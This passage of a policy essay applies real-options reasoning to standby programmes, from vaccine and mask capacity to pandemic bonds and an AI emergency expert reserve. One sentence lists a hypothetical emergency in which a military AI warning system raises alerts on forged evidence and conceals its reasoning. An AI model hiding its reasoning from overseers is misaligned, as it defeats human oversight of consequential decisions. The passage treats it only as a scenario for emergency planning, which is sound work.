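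Pindyck gives a small example of each. In the first, the opening phase of a project costs $1. Half the time that completes the project, and half the time it needs a second phase costing $4. The finished project is worth $2.80. The expected cost is $3, so a sponsor who had to commit to both phases would lose 20 cents on average. A sponsor who can stop after the first phase won't pay another $4 for something worth $2.80, so they pay $1 for a 50% chance of getting $2.80. Their average gain is 40 cents, which makes the first phase worth starting even though the whole project has a negative expected value.

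In the second example, a project costs $3 now and is worth $3.20. Next year its cost will be either $2 or $4, with equal probability. Starting now earns 20 cents. Waiting earns $1.20 half the time, or 60 cents on average, so it is better to wait.

Waiting a year would teach the first sponsor nothing, and starting work would teach the second nothing about next year's prices. (In the earlier example of a standby contract with a renewal fee, the news arrived by itself. The first sponsor here has to buy it.)

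Pindyck also solves the general case, in which a sponsor learns about costs gradually and can stop at any point. If there is only technical uncertainty and no interest to pay, the project is worth starting when its expected cost is below

V·(1 + s²/(1 + s²))

where V is the value of the finished project and s is the standard deviation of its total cost, as a share of the expected cost. If s is 25%, the expected cost can exceed the project's value by 6%. If s is 50%, it can exceed it by 20%, and if s is 100%, by half.

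Input-cost uncertainty has the opposite effect, and usually a stronger one. In Pindyck's main example, the finished project is worth 10 and the sponsor can spend 2 a year. With no uncertainty, the project is worth starting at an expected cost of up to 8.93. If input costs vary by 20% a year, that limit drops to 4.95. Adding technical uncertainty of nearly half the expected cost raises the limit only to 5.90.

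Pindyck applied the model to American nuclear power stations at the end of 1982, when a kilowatt of capacity was worth about $2,000 and the average plant's expected cost was $1,435. With technical uncertainty alone, a utility should have been willing to start a plant at an expected cost of up to $1,609 or even $1,881. Input-cost uncertainty lowered that limit to below $1,300 on a low estimate and below $900 on a high one, so the average plant was not worth starting. Most of this uncertainty came from unpredictable changes in regulation. A utility would have learned little from a pilot reactor about what regulators would demand five years later. Sponsors should therefore work out which kind of uncertainty matters most before they pay for a pilot.

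### When to pay for another stage

Sponsors may also be unsure what a finished project will be worth. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, give a rule for staged projects that bring in nothing until the end. The sponsor should pay for the next stage if

C ≤ σ·φ(μ/σ) / [1 − Φ(μ/σ)]

Here C is the expected cost of finishing, μ is the current estimate of the benefit, and σ is the standard deviation of that estimate. φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution functions. The table applies the rule to a project that would cost another 100 to finish.

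| Uncertainty about the benefit (σ) | Lowest expected benefit at which to continue |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 25 | 94 |
| 50 | 79 |
| 100 | 30 |
| 125 | about 0 |

Suppose finishing a project costs 100 and the expected benefit is 40. Finishing it whatever happens would lose 60 on average, but the next stage is still worth paying for because the sponsor will finish only if the results are good.

The rule assumes that uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. Roberts and Weitzman find that a sponsor should be even more willing to start a long project if the early stages remove most of the uncertainty. If most of it remains until late in the project, the decision to start is close to an ordinary comparison of cost and benefit. Their model fixes the order of the stages, but real sponsors can often choose it and should usually begin with a cheap stage that could show the project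 won't work.

Uncertainty that the work cannot reduce does not affect the rule. A pilot vaccine line, for example, may show whether a factory can switch products in two months, but not whether there will be a pandemic.

### The US Army's educational orders

Shortly before the Second World War, the US Army began to give civilian firms small contracts, called educational orders, for weapons and parts they had never made. The orders paid for special tools and gave workers practice with military specifications, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *gearing up victory*, which traces them to the National Defense Act of 1920. For years the idea had too little support in Congress, where members feared the Army would favor certain firms. Bokel and Clark, in *Acquisition in World War II*, explain that a law of June 1938 exempted the orders from competitive bidding, but only for firms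 large enough to handle big wartime contracts.

The Army planned to spend the first $2 million within twelve months, according to *War "Education" for Industry Near* (2009), a reprinted news story from the time. The story gives the example of a clock manufacturer that might make metal parts for artillery range-finders. Army branches had to report which vital munitions would be hardest to obtain in a war, and a special board used their answers to distribute the orders.

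Pressed Steel Car, a Pittsburgh company, had an order for 15,000 shell forgings, according to TIME's *manufacturing munitions makers*. Murray, a Dallas maker of machinery for cottonseed oil mills, had one for 5,000 shell casings. Pressed Steel Car had also ordered a new forging machine that could make 170 to 180 shells an hour. At that rate it could fill its educational order in less than 90 hours, so it was evidently preparing for much larger ones.

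In spring 1939 Winchester received an order for 500 M1 rifles, along with a tool, a fixture and a gauge for each part. American Rifleman's *The Winchester Garand* explains that the Army wanted to see whether the company was suitable before giving it a large contract, and that either side could withdraw afterwards. Winchester finished its first rifles on 27 December 1940, according to American Rifleman's *Wartime Winchesters*. Even an experienced gunmaker had needed about 20 months. If Winchester had started when the United States entered the war in December 1941, a similar delay would have pushed its first rifles back to the summer of 1943.

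Estimates of the programme's size differ. Bokel and Clark write that Congress eventually appropriated about $50 million, including money for production studies and for buying and storing special equipment. Reed, Dickson and Hodge (1984), in *Resource Management*, write that only a few million dollars had become available before rearmament turned educational orders into production contracts. The larger figure probably includes money that came too late for small trial orders.

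Reed and colleagues report that the Army's Ordnance Department found the educational orders of significant value in preparing contractors for wartime work. The department had an interest in that conclusion because it was judging its own service's programme. American factories made nearly 88,000 tanks between 1940 and 1945, compared with 1,000 in the preceding five years, but neither history estimates how much the orders contributed to wartime output. Given the small sums, they probably saved some months at particular factories but added little to the total. Bokel and Clark also credit the orders with opening the way for other exceptions to competitive bidding. If that is right, government buyers may have learned as much from them as manufacturers did.

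Small orders could not reveal shortages that appeared only when all the firms expanded at once. Machine tools ran short early in the rearmament, and Reed and colleagues note that nearly all machine-gun plants were in areas with severe shortages of workers. A firm with one trial order might have had no trouble finding enough tools or workers.

A factory could also learn to make a part and then find no buyers. In autumn 1940 the Air Corps saw that a shortage of shock-absorbing struts was holding up aircraft production, so the government paid several tool companies to convert their factories. A year later many of the new plants stood idle, although strut production was still far behind demand. The aircraft builders preferred their established suppliers, even when they had to wait longer.

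Sponsors who expect a shared bottleneck may do better to pay to relieve it directly. During the Korean War, the US government promised, on certain machine-tool orders, to buy any tools that manufacturers could not sell elsewhere. In four months it placed contracts for more than 50,000 machines, worth over $800 million. It lost only about 1% of that amount.

### Contract teachers in Kenya

A pilot can also mislead if the organisation running it is not the one that will run the expanded programme. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*. Charities in western Kenya and India had already raised test scores by hiring extra teachers on short contracts, outside the civil service. Kenya's government then decided to hire 18,000 contract teachers, and the researchers built an experiment into the programme.

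Researchers chose 192 schools across the country and randomly divided them into three groups of 64. In the first group, the charity World Vision managed an extra contract teacher at each school. In the second, the Ministry of Education did so under the same contract terms. The third group received no extra teachers.

Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools, enough to move an average pupil past about 7% of the others. In the ministry's schools, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

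Measurable differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. Bold and colleagues blame delays in carrying out the programme and opposition from officials and the teachers' union, which campaigned for permanent jobs that the government eventually agreed to provide. A teacher who expects a permanent job has less reason to fear losing a short contract, so the same contract terms could affect the two groups differently. This explanation is less certain than the result, because the researchers randomised who managed the teachers but could not randomise the union's campaign.

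The charities' pilots accurately showed what charities could do, but that may be useless to a government. Suppose full expansion costs 100 and brings in 150 if the programme works under the government. Officials think there is a 50% chance of that, so expanding without a pilot would lose 25 on average. A pilot that costs 5 and always correctly predicts whether the programme would work under the government makes the plan worth 20 on average.

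Suppose a charity runs the pilot instead, and the pilot succeeds whenever the government would, but also in 60% of the cases in which the government would fail. A successful pilot then raises the probability that the government would succeed from 50% to only 62.5%, below the 67% needed to make expansion worthwhile. Officials should not expand whether the pilot succeeds or fails, so the money they spent on it is wasted. If they take a success at face value and expand, the plan loses 10 on average.

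### What makes a pilot useful for a decision about scale

A pilot works as an option on a larger programme only if its result can properly change the decision to expand. It therefore needs the same organisation, rules and quality of staff that the larger programme would have. Staff quality is easy to get wrong because a pilot with ten inspectors can hire the ten best applicants, while a programme with 500 has to hire many who are less able. A more representative pilot would offer the salary planned for the larger programme and choose at random among applicants who meet its planned hiring standard.

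The pilot should also test whatever is most likely to prevent expansion. The Army did this fairly well when it asked its branches which munitions would be hardest to obtain. BARDA did it badly, ordering small clinical batches from factories that would have to make vaccine for a whole country. A small pilot cannot test for a shortage that only a large programme would create, so the sponsor needs other evidence in that case, such as a count of qualified people.

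The sponsor should set a decision date, and the result that would justify expansion, before the pilot begins. Otherwise an ambiguous result can lead to one extension after another. The date also has to leave enough time to expand. Winchester's first rifles came too late to inform the decision to rearm, although the Army could have learned something earlier from the company's progress with tools and gauges. When the final result will take years, the sponsor should choose an intermediate result that will be available in time for the decision.

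### Delay and vested interests

Critics object that officials use pilots as a substitute for action. This is a serious problem when the case for acting is already strong. If the officials in the last example were 80% sure that the programme would work, expanding immediately would be worth 20, and running an accurate pilot first would be worth 35, assuming it caused no delay. If waiting for the pilot reduces the benefit of 150 by more than about 19, immediate expansion is better. Officials can shorten the delay by starting slow but cheap steps, such as finding sites, while the pilot runs.

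Others worry that pilots are too hard to stop, because the people who benefit from them will defend them. In Pindyck's first example, the opening phase is worth 40 cents if the sponsor can always stop, but only 10 cents if there is an even chance that political pressure would force the sponsor to pay for an expensive second phase. If that chance is above two-thirds, the sponsor should not start.

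Sponsors can also stop too readily. Pindyck cites a model by MacKie-Mason in which the managers who decide whether to continue abandon too many projects, because their interests and information differ from those of the investors who pay. But in public programmes, pressure to continue is probably the more common problem, and it grows with the number of people whose jobs are at stake. The Kenyan experiment placed teachers in only 128 schools, and it is hard to imagine them winning permanent jobs by themselves. The national programme had 18,000 teachers. A sponsor who wants to be able to stop should therefore decide before the pilot involves enough people to press for its continuation.

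## Deciding to expand in time

A successful pilot and a well-maintained plant are both wasted if nobody orders the expansion. Let q be the probability that officials order it when they should. In the two-stage example, the first stage costs 10 and the right to expand is worth 40, so the plan is worth

−10 + 40q

This is 30 if officials always act, but the first stage loses money if q is below 25%. An order that comes too late counts as no order because, in the example, late capacity is worth only what it costs.

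Doubts about q and readiness compound. If officials order the expansion 60% of the time and the plant works 70% of the time, the government gets timely capacity in only 42% of the cases where it needs it. The plan is then worth about 7, assuming a failed plant costs nothing extra.

### The idle mask lines

On 22 January 2020, the day after the United States detected its first case of Covid-19, Michael Bowen of Prestige Ameritech, a mask maker near Fort Worth, Texas, wrote to the federal health department, HHS. He said the company had four idle production lines for N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that hospital staff wear against airborne infection. He said the lines would be difficult and expensive to restart but could make 1.7 million masks a week. An HHS official replied the same day that the government was nowhere near ready to answer, according to a Washington Post investigation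 reprinted by the Sun Journal.

Rick Bright, then the head of BARDA, pressed Bowen's case inside the department. On 27 January he asked his deputy whether BARDA could divert money from vaccines and other programmes to buy masks. HHS staff took another five weeks to begin collecting information from mask makers, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. On 21 March HHS ordered about 600 million N95 masks from six large manufacturers, according to a letter from two Democratic members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Warren (2020). Prestige Ameritech got a $9.5 million order on 7 April for a million masks a month, which it could fill without using its idle lines, and those lines were still idle in May.

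Officials gave different explanations. One said that HHS didn't have the money at the time, and another said that contracts take longer than anyone would like. Peter Navarro, a White House adviser, said the company was extremely difficult to work with. These could all be true, but Bowen had spent years asking for what BARDA calls a "warm base" contract, under which the government would pay extra for American masks and the company would keep its spare lines in working order. Because the government never signed one, it had to find the money and negotiate terms during the emergency.

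The idle lines would not have prevented the shortage, because even a full year's output would have covered only 2.5% of the 3.5 billion masks HHS thought the country needed. The lines also needed 100 new workers and government approval, and Bowen told Congress in May that reaching peak output would take three to four months, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Not just Trump, 15 years of fed inaction led to shortage* (2020). An order in January would therefore have brought full production in late April or May, and each month of delay meant about 7 million fewer masks.

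It might still have been a good purchase. Prestige Ameritech was charging 79 cents a mask, so a year's output from the four lines would have cost about $70 million. The government later agreed to pay a distributor with no experience of medical supplies $55 million for 10 million masks.

### The World Bank's pandemic insurance

The World Bank tried to avoid leaving this kind of decision to officials. After Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014 and donors were slow to respond, it set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to get money to the world's poorest countries quickly. Investors bought $320 million of bonds, and reinsurance companies took on another $105 million of risk. Both groups earned a high return, but if an outbreak met written conditions, they would lose some or all of their money and the Bank would distribute it.

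For a coronavirus, at least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak. Countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank had to have 250 deaths in total, with at least 20 in each of two or more countries, and cases had to be growing exponentially. Most of the dates below come from the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Official start of the outbreak |
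| 24 March 2020 | The 12 weeks end |
| 31 March | Growth condition first met |
| 16 April | An independent company reports that all conditions have been met |
| 27 April | The facility allocates $195.84 million to 64 countries |
| 30 September | All the money has reached its recipients |

By 16 April Covid-19 had killed almost 150,000 people, and more than five weeks had passed since the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020). Most of the delay in the bonds' payout was built into the contract. Tacheva, Brown and colleagues report in *The devil’s in the detail* (2025) that the money could not have arrived before 9 April.

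The Bank points out that the eligible countries had only 4,653 reported cases when the conditions were met, or 0.62% of the world total, so by that measure the payment was early. But poor countries often had little capacity to find and record cases, and money for protective equipment does the most good before an outbreak takes hold. The rules prevented payments that early, because only countries that already had cases could receive anything.

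The insurance had already failed to pay for Ebola. An outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed almost 2,300 people, but neighbouring Uganda recorded only a few deaths, fewer than the 20 required for a payout. The facility also had a smaller pot of donors' money that a committee could spend at its discretion. That pot paid $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in Congo, and transfers took only days once the committee approved them.

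Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, told reporters that the triggers had to be late and complicated to make a payout unlikely. Investors would have demanded an even higher return for bonds that paid out sooner or more often, so the Bank saved on the premium by accepting a lower q.

Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and the insurance paid out $195.84 million, which looks like a good deal only because a pandemic arrived within three years. Tacheva and colleagues cite an estimate that the insurance cost $39 million a year and had an expected payout of $20 million. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, argues that the Bank did not need the insurance because it could easily borrow such sums. By early April 2020 the Bank had already committed around $10 billion of new money to the poorest countries without waiting for the bonds to pay out. The Bank let the facility close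 in 2021.

### Choosing a trigger

Expansion can start when a measurement crosses a threshold or when experts declare an emergency. Either trigger can release money automatically or leave the final decision to politicians.

| Trigger | Risk of false alarm | Risk of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Measured threshold | Low if the threshold is high | High if data are slow or the danger takes an unexpected form |
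| Expert declaration | Moderate, because experts must judge unclear evidence | Moderate, because experts may wait for more certainty |
| Automatic release of money | As high as for the signal that releases it, and harder to reverse | Low once the signal comes |
| Political discretion | Usually low for expensive steps | High if officials still have to find money and agree on contracts |

A measured threshold works well when the measurement is quick and closely related to the damage. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, a Caribbean insurance fund announced within hours that it would pay, because its trigger was broadly the earthquake's magnitude. Deaths from a new disease are a much slower signal. According to the Center for Global Development, the estimated monthly cost of fighting Ebola in 2014 rose about a hundredfold in roughly the time the World Bank's insurance takes to pay.

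Experts can respond to a danger that nobody described in advance. If the insurance had paid out on the WHO's declaration, the money would have been available more than a month sooner. But a declaration that costs investors or governments a lot of money will attract lobbying, which could make the experts slower to declare the next time.

I am wary of treating the World Bank's facility as evidence against automatic triggers, or the mask lines as evidence against discretion, though people often do.

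The committee that funded the response to the Ebola outbreaks used its discretion and acted quickly because donors had already paid in the money. HHS officials also had discretion, but by one account they had no money to spend. A law can give officials standing authority to act, as emergency powers over AI companies would, but the officials also need a budget and a contract they can use immediately.

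Warnings in the two-stage example are always clear. In practice officials will sometimes expand when the danger isn't real and lose the 100 that expansion costs. If f is the probability that they do so when there is no danger, the plan is worth

−10 + 40q − 80f

| Trigger (invented figures) | q | f | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 1% | 9 |
| Looser | 90% | 10% | 18 |
| Very loose | 95% | 30% | 4 |

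The best trigger for expansion in this case gives a false alarm one time in ten. A government that insisted on a trigger with almost no false alarms would lose half the value of its plan.

How sure should officials be before they act? If a false alarm loses L and timely action gains G when the danger is real, they should act once the probability of danger is above

L / (L + G)

Suppose full expansion loses 100 if the alarm is false and gains 200 if the danger is real. If officials must decide now or never, they should expand whenever the probability of real danger is above 33%. Now suppose they can start with a smaller step, such as hiring staff and ordering materials, that loses only 5 if they cancel it. Even if this head start gains only 50 when the danger is real, it is worth taking at any probability above 9%. Between 9% and 33%, officials should take the first step and look for better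 evidence before ordering the rest.

The first step has to be cheap to reverse for the supplier as well as the buyer. During the 2009 flu pandemic, the mask maker Prestige Ameritech built more machines, bought an abandoned factory and tripled its workforce. Bowen (2020), in *Statement to House Subcommittee on Health*, told Congress that most hospitals went back to cheaper foreign masks after saying they would stay with the company, which survived by laying off 150 people. In 2020 Bowen refused to hire 100 people "based on a maybe" and wanted orders that the government could not cancel.

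If the government in the example had to pay the supplier another 15 for a cancelled start, L would rise from 5 to 20 and the threshold from 9% to 29%. This would remove most of the advantage of a small first step. Buyers should therefore agree on cancellation terms before the emergency, when the supplier has fewer other customers to turn to.

### When nothing counts as a reason to stop

Officials also have to recognise when to let an option lapse. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that organisations are often so bad at this that option reasoning misleads them. Paying in instalments limits losses only if the investor stops paying when the news is bad.

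The holder of a share option gets clear information because the market sets the share price, the holder can't influence it, and the option expires on a fixed date. A company developing a new technology has none of these advantages, because its own work produces the information and it can change its goal along the way. If engineers miss a target, they can ask for another year or try a different method. If customers reject the product, the company can look for other customers. Although a company can prove that a project works, no result can prove that it never will, which Adner and Levinthal call the "impossibility of proving failure".

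People inside the organisation also have different interests. An executive with twenty projects can drop one with little loss, but the manager who runs it may lose a career. At one technology firm, staff used the name "death row" for projects that the company had formally marked for closure but that continued anyway.

Adner and Levinthal recommend fixing the goal, the milestones and the deadline at the start. They admit that a team that must stop on schedule may abandon a useful discovery that nobody had planned for. They therefore think option reasoning suits well-defined investments, such as a foreign factory or a licence, better than open-ended research.

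McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow reply in the same journal issue, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, that this definition is far too narrow. Investors can also change a project's scale or put it to a different use, and this flexibility is valuable even if they never close the project. The paper adds that criteria fixed at the start reflect what people knew then, so following them rigidly means ignoring what people have learned from the project since. It also lists other ways to stop a failing project, such as publicly limiting its budget, replacing its leaders, or assigning different people to start and evaluate projects.

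Kogut and Kulatilaka (2004), in *Real options pricing and organizations*, accept that managers have biases but expect organisations to develop rules of thumb to counter them, because organisations that handle staged investments badly will suffer for it. *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004) argues that continued funding of failing projects occurs mainly outside unregulated, profit-making companies. It also defends flexible timing when returns are volatile.

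Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *Real options and real tradeoffs*, replied that their critics were treating a real trade-off as an implementation problem. An organisation that stops projects efficiently will lose some discoveries, and better management can't entirely prevent that. The exchange seems to have hurt the standing of real options theory. *Deepening the real options debate*, a recent attempt to revive the theory, concedes that the replies made it look as though real options had lost.

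For public standby programmes, Adner and Levinthal's argument is more convincing than the replies to it. Two of the replies rely on competition or the profit motive to discipline managers, and a government office has little of either. But Adner and Levinthal's warning applies much more to some programmes than to others. A vaccine contract like Germany's is well defined, and an inspector can find that the supplier has failed, while an office with a mandate to "improve preparedness" can always find something else to prepare for. McGrath and colleagues' advice to separate those who run a project from those who judge it would help with such an office. The office could still propose a new goal, but it would have to compete for new money.

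The cost of never stopping also depends on the size of the later payments. In the earlier example with a renewal fee, a government that always renews has a plan worth 20 instead of 23. If it renews sensibly but orders the expansion only half the time, the plan is worth 4. So with cheap standby capacity, failing to expand is the more expensive mistake. With a costly project, failing to stop can be more expensive, as in Pindyck's first example, where a sponsor who can't stop loses money on average.

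### Does a small programme delay stronger action?

Another objection is that a small standby programme makes people feel safe, so they put off the larger measures they need. The World Bank's facility is a plausible example. In 2017 the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, said that cash would now go out with the first case of Ebola, and a promotional video said that the facility could have saved thousands of lives in 2014. Jonas (2019), in *Pandemic bonds*, argued that better disease surveillance and diagnostics would reduce the threat more than "flashy financing schemes". Jonas cited World Bank analyses in which poor countries' spending on basic human and animal health systems returned 25% to 88% a year.

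This shows that the Bank oversold the facility and that there were probably better uses for the money, but not that anyone cut or postponed other spending because of it. When Covid-19 came, the Bank committed billions before the insurance paid anything. Germany's government did point to its other reserve contracts when members of parliament asked about BioNTech's closures. That is the sort of answer we would expect if the objection were right, but the government may not have planned to do more anyway.

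The history of the American mask supply is some evidence against the objection. In 2007 a BARDA presentation estimated that a pandemic would require 5.3 billion N95 masks, 50 times the number in the national stockpile, and warned that industry could not make up the difference. The government had no standby contract with Prestige Ameritech that might have reassured it, but it still didn't fix the problem over the next 13 years. This is only one case, but it suggests that refusing a small programme doesn't reliably lead to a large one.

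The objection is strongest when a full build is both needed and politically achievable. In the version of the two-stage example where timely capacity prevents 30,000 of harm, building everything now is worth 5,900. The first stage is worth 2,980 if officials would order the expansion only half the time (q = 50%). If starting with the first stage rules out a full build, doing so causes more harm than good when the government would otherwise have had a better than 51% chance of building everything at once. If q were 90%, that chance would have to be above 91%.

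Better evidence would come from comparing similar governments before and after some of them started a standby programme. The objection would gain support if the governments that started one then spent less on other preparations than the rest, or if their officials cited the programme when rejecting larger proposals. It would lose support if their other spending held steady or rose, or if the programme's staff and test results helped win further funding. Survey experiments could also test whether people who learn about a small programme become less willing to pay for a large one.

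## AI emergency staff, contracts and legal powers

In an AI emergency, a government would mainly need people who understand the system that has gone wrong, and the authority to act on their advice. Neither takes years of construction. A government can vet experts, obtain their security clearances, sign contracts, rehearse a plan and draft rules well in advance, and all of this costs little compared with reserving a vaccine factory. But a preparation is useful only if it removes a step that would otherwise delay the response, and a list of experts' names may not do that.

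### How quickly the US government can bring in experts

*Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, November 2025) examines how fast American agencies could recruit outside experts in an AI crisis. The team, which included lawyers from the Institute for Law & AI, interviewed current and former officials and outside specialists, searched public records and described seven possible emergencies. In one, a hostile state exploits a hidden weakness in the AI system that defends the power grid. In another, a military warning system raises alert levels based on forged evidence and conceals its reasoning.

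The team sorted the skills these emergencies would require into eight groups and looked for people who have them. Most of those people work outside government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the leading federal body for assessing AI models, had slightly more than 20 staff. The team then asked the same six questions about each hiring method: whom an agency can hire, how, how quickly, who pays, what work the person may do, and who has a conflict of interest. It left out ordinary competitive hiring as too slow, and three of the methods it considered looked most useful.

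| Method | Open to staff of AI companies? | Usual time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | No, only universities, nonprofits and similar bodies | 3 to 6 months, sometimes a year | Needs an agreement with each employer |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Yes | Can be fast, but internal reviews may slow it | Cannot do the work of regular staff |
| "Critical hiring need" appointment | Yes | Weeks or months | 60 days in any 12 months |

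The study's main finding is that even these expedited methods routinely take three to six months. That figure comes largely from a guide to normal hiring by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works on the civil service. O'Brien and colleagues think an agency could conceivably hire someone through the third method in days or a couple of weeks during a crisis. So hiring paperwork is probably not the worst obstacle.

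Security clearances are harder to speed up, because investigators have to interview the applicant's relatives, friends, neighbours and former colleagues. A Secret clearance takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months, often close to a year or more. An agency might hire somebody within two weeks and then wait six months before it could show them the evidence. Interim clearances can save several months, but some agencies restrict them so heavily that the holder can do little useful work.

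A new Top Secret clearance costs the agency a little over $5,000, so a government could clear 200 people in advance for about $1 million and remove at least six months of lead time for them. That is a very good price if waiting for clearances would otherwise delay their work.

Some emergency work involves no secrets, such as reproducing a fault in a public AI model, and doesn't require a security clearance. A government that prepared only cleared citizens would exclude many of the best people from this work. Non-citizens cannot get a clearance, and they received 59% of the AI doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022. Some agencies also reject applicants for past drug use that other agencies would overlook. The government should probably keep a second list, open to people without clearances, for work that involves no secrets.

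### The conflict-of-interest barrier

Many employees of AI companies hold shares or rights to future shares. They are unlikely to sell these for a few weeks of public service, and if they keep them, their advice could affect their own wealth.

American law has a looser category for short-term staff, the "special government employee", who may work up to 130 days a year and keep a normal salary from an outside employer. But criminal law still bars them from taking a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their finances. When a company's model causes an emergency, that company's engineers know the most about it and also have the most money at stake. An agency can seek a waiver for each engineer, which takes time, or keep the engineer out of some decisions, which may waste their knowledge.

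Restrictions that apply after the emergency are a further deterrent. Former officials may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter in which they played a substantial part. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's lawyers cautiously read this as barring any involvement in the same matter after a researcher returns to the university. Someone who has spent years on a problem might refuse to help for that reason alone.

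These personal rules generally do not apply to a contractor's staff, though the contractor may have conflicts of its own. If a company's model has failed, a contract or a legal duty to assist is therefore probably better than making its engineers temporary officials. Reservists from outside the company can check what its engineers report.

### A reserve corps and "zero-hour" contracts

O’Brien and colleagues propose a National AI Reserve Corps of experts from companies, universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres. A permanent office would recruit them, arrange their clearances and train them with the agencies they would join, perhaps twice a year. They would keep their ordinary jobs until the government called them up, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists.

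The study compares four possible hosts for the corps without choosing one. The White House would attract applicants, but a new president could easily drop the programme. The Department of Energy has scientists and long experience of working with outside laboratories, though emergencies are not its main business. The Department of Homeland Security handles emergencies, but several researchers at leading AI companies said they would be less likely to join a programme it ran. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has expertise in the subject but few staff to spare.

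The second proposal is a "zero-hour" contract. The government clears experts and issues their badges in advance, and they bill only for the hours they work. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already signs contracts for goods and services before disasters.

Agencies can sign a framework contract with several companies and issue individual orders later. Setting up the framework usually takes several months or more. Experts told O'Brien and colleagues that each order then takes weeks, or at worst one or two months. They warn that days matter in a crisis, so a framework alone would be too slow. The agency and the company would also need to agree on the first order beforehand, including the tasks, named staff and hourly rates.

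A contract that pays nothing between emergencies also gives the expert little reason to turn down other work, attend exercises or answer the phone at night. A modest annual fee, paid on condition that the expert takes part in exercises and unannounced call-outs, would make the arrangement more reliable for the government.

### Who would answer the call

The experts' employers may need them in the same emergency. If thieves steal the core files of one leading model, every other AI company will want to keep its own security staff. O'Brien and colleagues recognise that employers may resist lending people just when they are most valuable. Job protection helps an employee who wants to go, but it doesn't require anyone to go or protect a bonus or promotion that depends on staying.

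A mixed reserve is less exposed to this problem. Suppose 60% of company staff answer the call in an emergency that leaves their employers alone, but only 15% when the AI companies are under attack. Suppose 80% of members from universities, nonprofits and research centres come in either case. (All the percentages are invented.)

| Reserve of 200 people | AI companies unaffected | AI companies under attack |
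|---|---|---|
| All from AI companies | 120 arrive | 30 arrive |
| 80 from AI companies, 120 from elsewhere | 144 arrive | 108 arrive |

The mixed reserve sends far more people when the companies are in trouble, but only 12 of the 108 work at an AI company, compared with 30 in the other reserve. If the emergency requires recent experience with the largest models, those 12 may matter more than the other 96. The government could ask each company to name a few people it would release even while under attack, and pay for that promise separately. It could also recruit people who recently left the companies.

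Reservists' everyday work keeps their knowledge current, which gives them a clear advantage over permanent officials. But the government's records about them go out of date as people change jobs, projects and citizenship, and a contractor's employee who has not had access to classified information for more than 24 months needs a new clearance. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an AI Corps in 2024, and some had left by the time of the study. The department's advisory board of AI leaders ended in March 2025.

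The earlier formula for testing idle capacity also works for a list of experts. If each entry becomes wrong at an average rate of 0.3 a year, checking the list every three months keeps it about 96% accurate on average. Yearly checks give 86%, and checks every two years give 75%. Telephoning 200 people four times a year is a small job, so checking only every two years is hard to justify.

### Europe's prepaid incident responders

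The EU Cybersecurity Reserve already works roughly this way for cyberattacks. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, contracts with private firms to help member states, EU institutions and some other countries respond to and recover from large incidents. The European Commission gave ENISA this task in August 2025, with 36 million euros over three years, according to MLex's *Enisa takes charge of EU Cybersecurity Reserve, receives EUR36 million funding* (2025). ENISA checks who ultimately controls each firm before admitting it to the reserve.

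The budget is 12 million euros a year. If an expert costs 1,500 euros a day (an assumption) and all the money goes on experts, that buys 8,000 days of work, or 200 people for 40 days. This would be substantial help for one country in one emergency, but little for a whole continent. In June 2026 the EU gave Ukraine access to its cybersecurity reserve, so Ukraine can now ask for help with forensics and recovery when an attack exceeds the capacity of its own teams, according to The Record's *EU grants Ukraine access to cybersecurity reserve for major attacks*. Ukraine faces constant Russian cyberattacks, so it could use up much of the reserve unless the budget grows.

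ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* explains that users can convert unused days, where the contract allows, into services that help prevent or prepare for incidents. If that work is worth 70% of what it costs, a year without any incident wastes 3.6 million euros instead of 12 million. The responders may also get to know systems that they later have to repair. This feature is the most useful one for AI. A government could use the spare hours in an AI retainer to test its own AI systems or train its officials.

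If users convert every spare day to preparedness work by September, none will be left for an attack in October. Providers may also come to prefer preparedness work, because they can schedule it, and hire mainly for that. A contract could avoid both problems by holding back a minimum number of days until the end of each year.

The EU first tested the Reserve on 10 and 11 June 2026, according to Pisonero Hernández's *EU tests Cybersecurity Reserve in joint exercise simulating cyberattacks on rail networks*. The exercise simulated attacks on ports and railways and involved more than 5,000 people. ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) mentions a "significant number of services delivered" during the move from an older support programme to the Reserve. But that phrase does not separate emergency calls from preparedness work, so it is poor evidence of how the Reserve performs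 under pressure. In a large attack, the providers' private customers might want the same people at the same time.

### What a reserve of 200 people would cost

The estimate below uses the federal pay ceiling for temporary experts, about $163,000 a year or $627 per working day. The clearance cost is slightly above the basic rate. The other figures are assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
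|---|---|---|
| Retainers | $10,000 per member | $2.0 million |
| Training pay | 10 days per member | $1.3 million |
| Travel | Two trips per member at $2,500 each | $1.0 million |
| Clearances | 40 new members a year at $6,000 each | $0.2 million |
| Permanent office | 12 staff at $250,000 each, including benefits and overheads | $3.0 million |
| Exercises and secure equipment | Fixed sum | $1.5 million |
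| Total | | $9.0 million |

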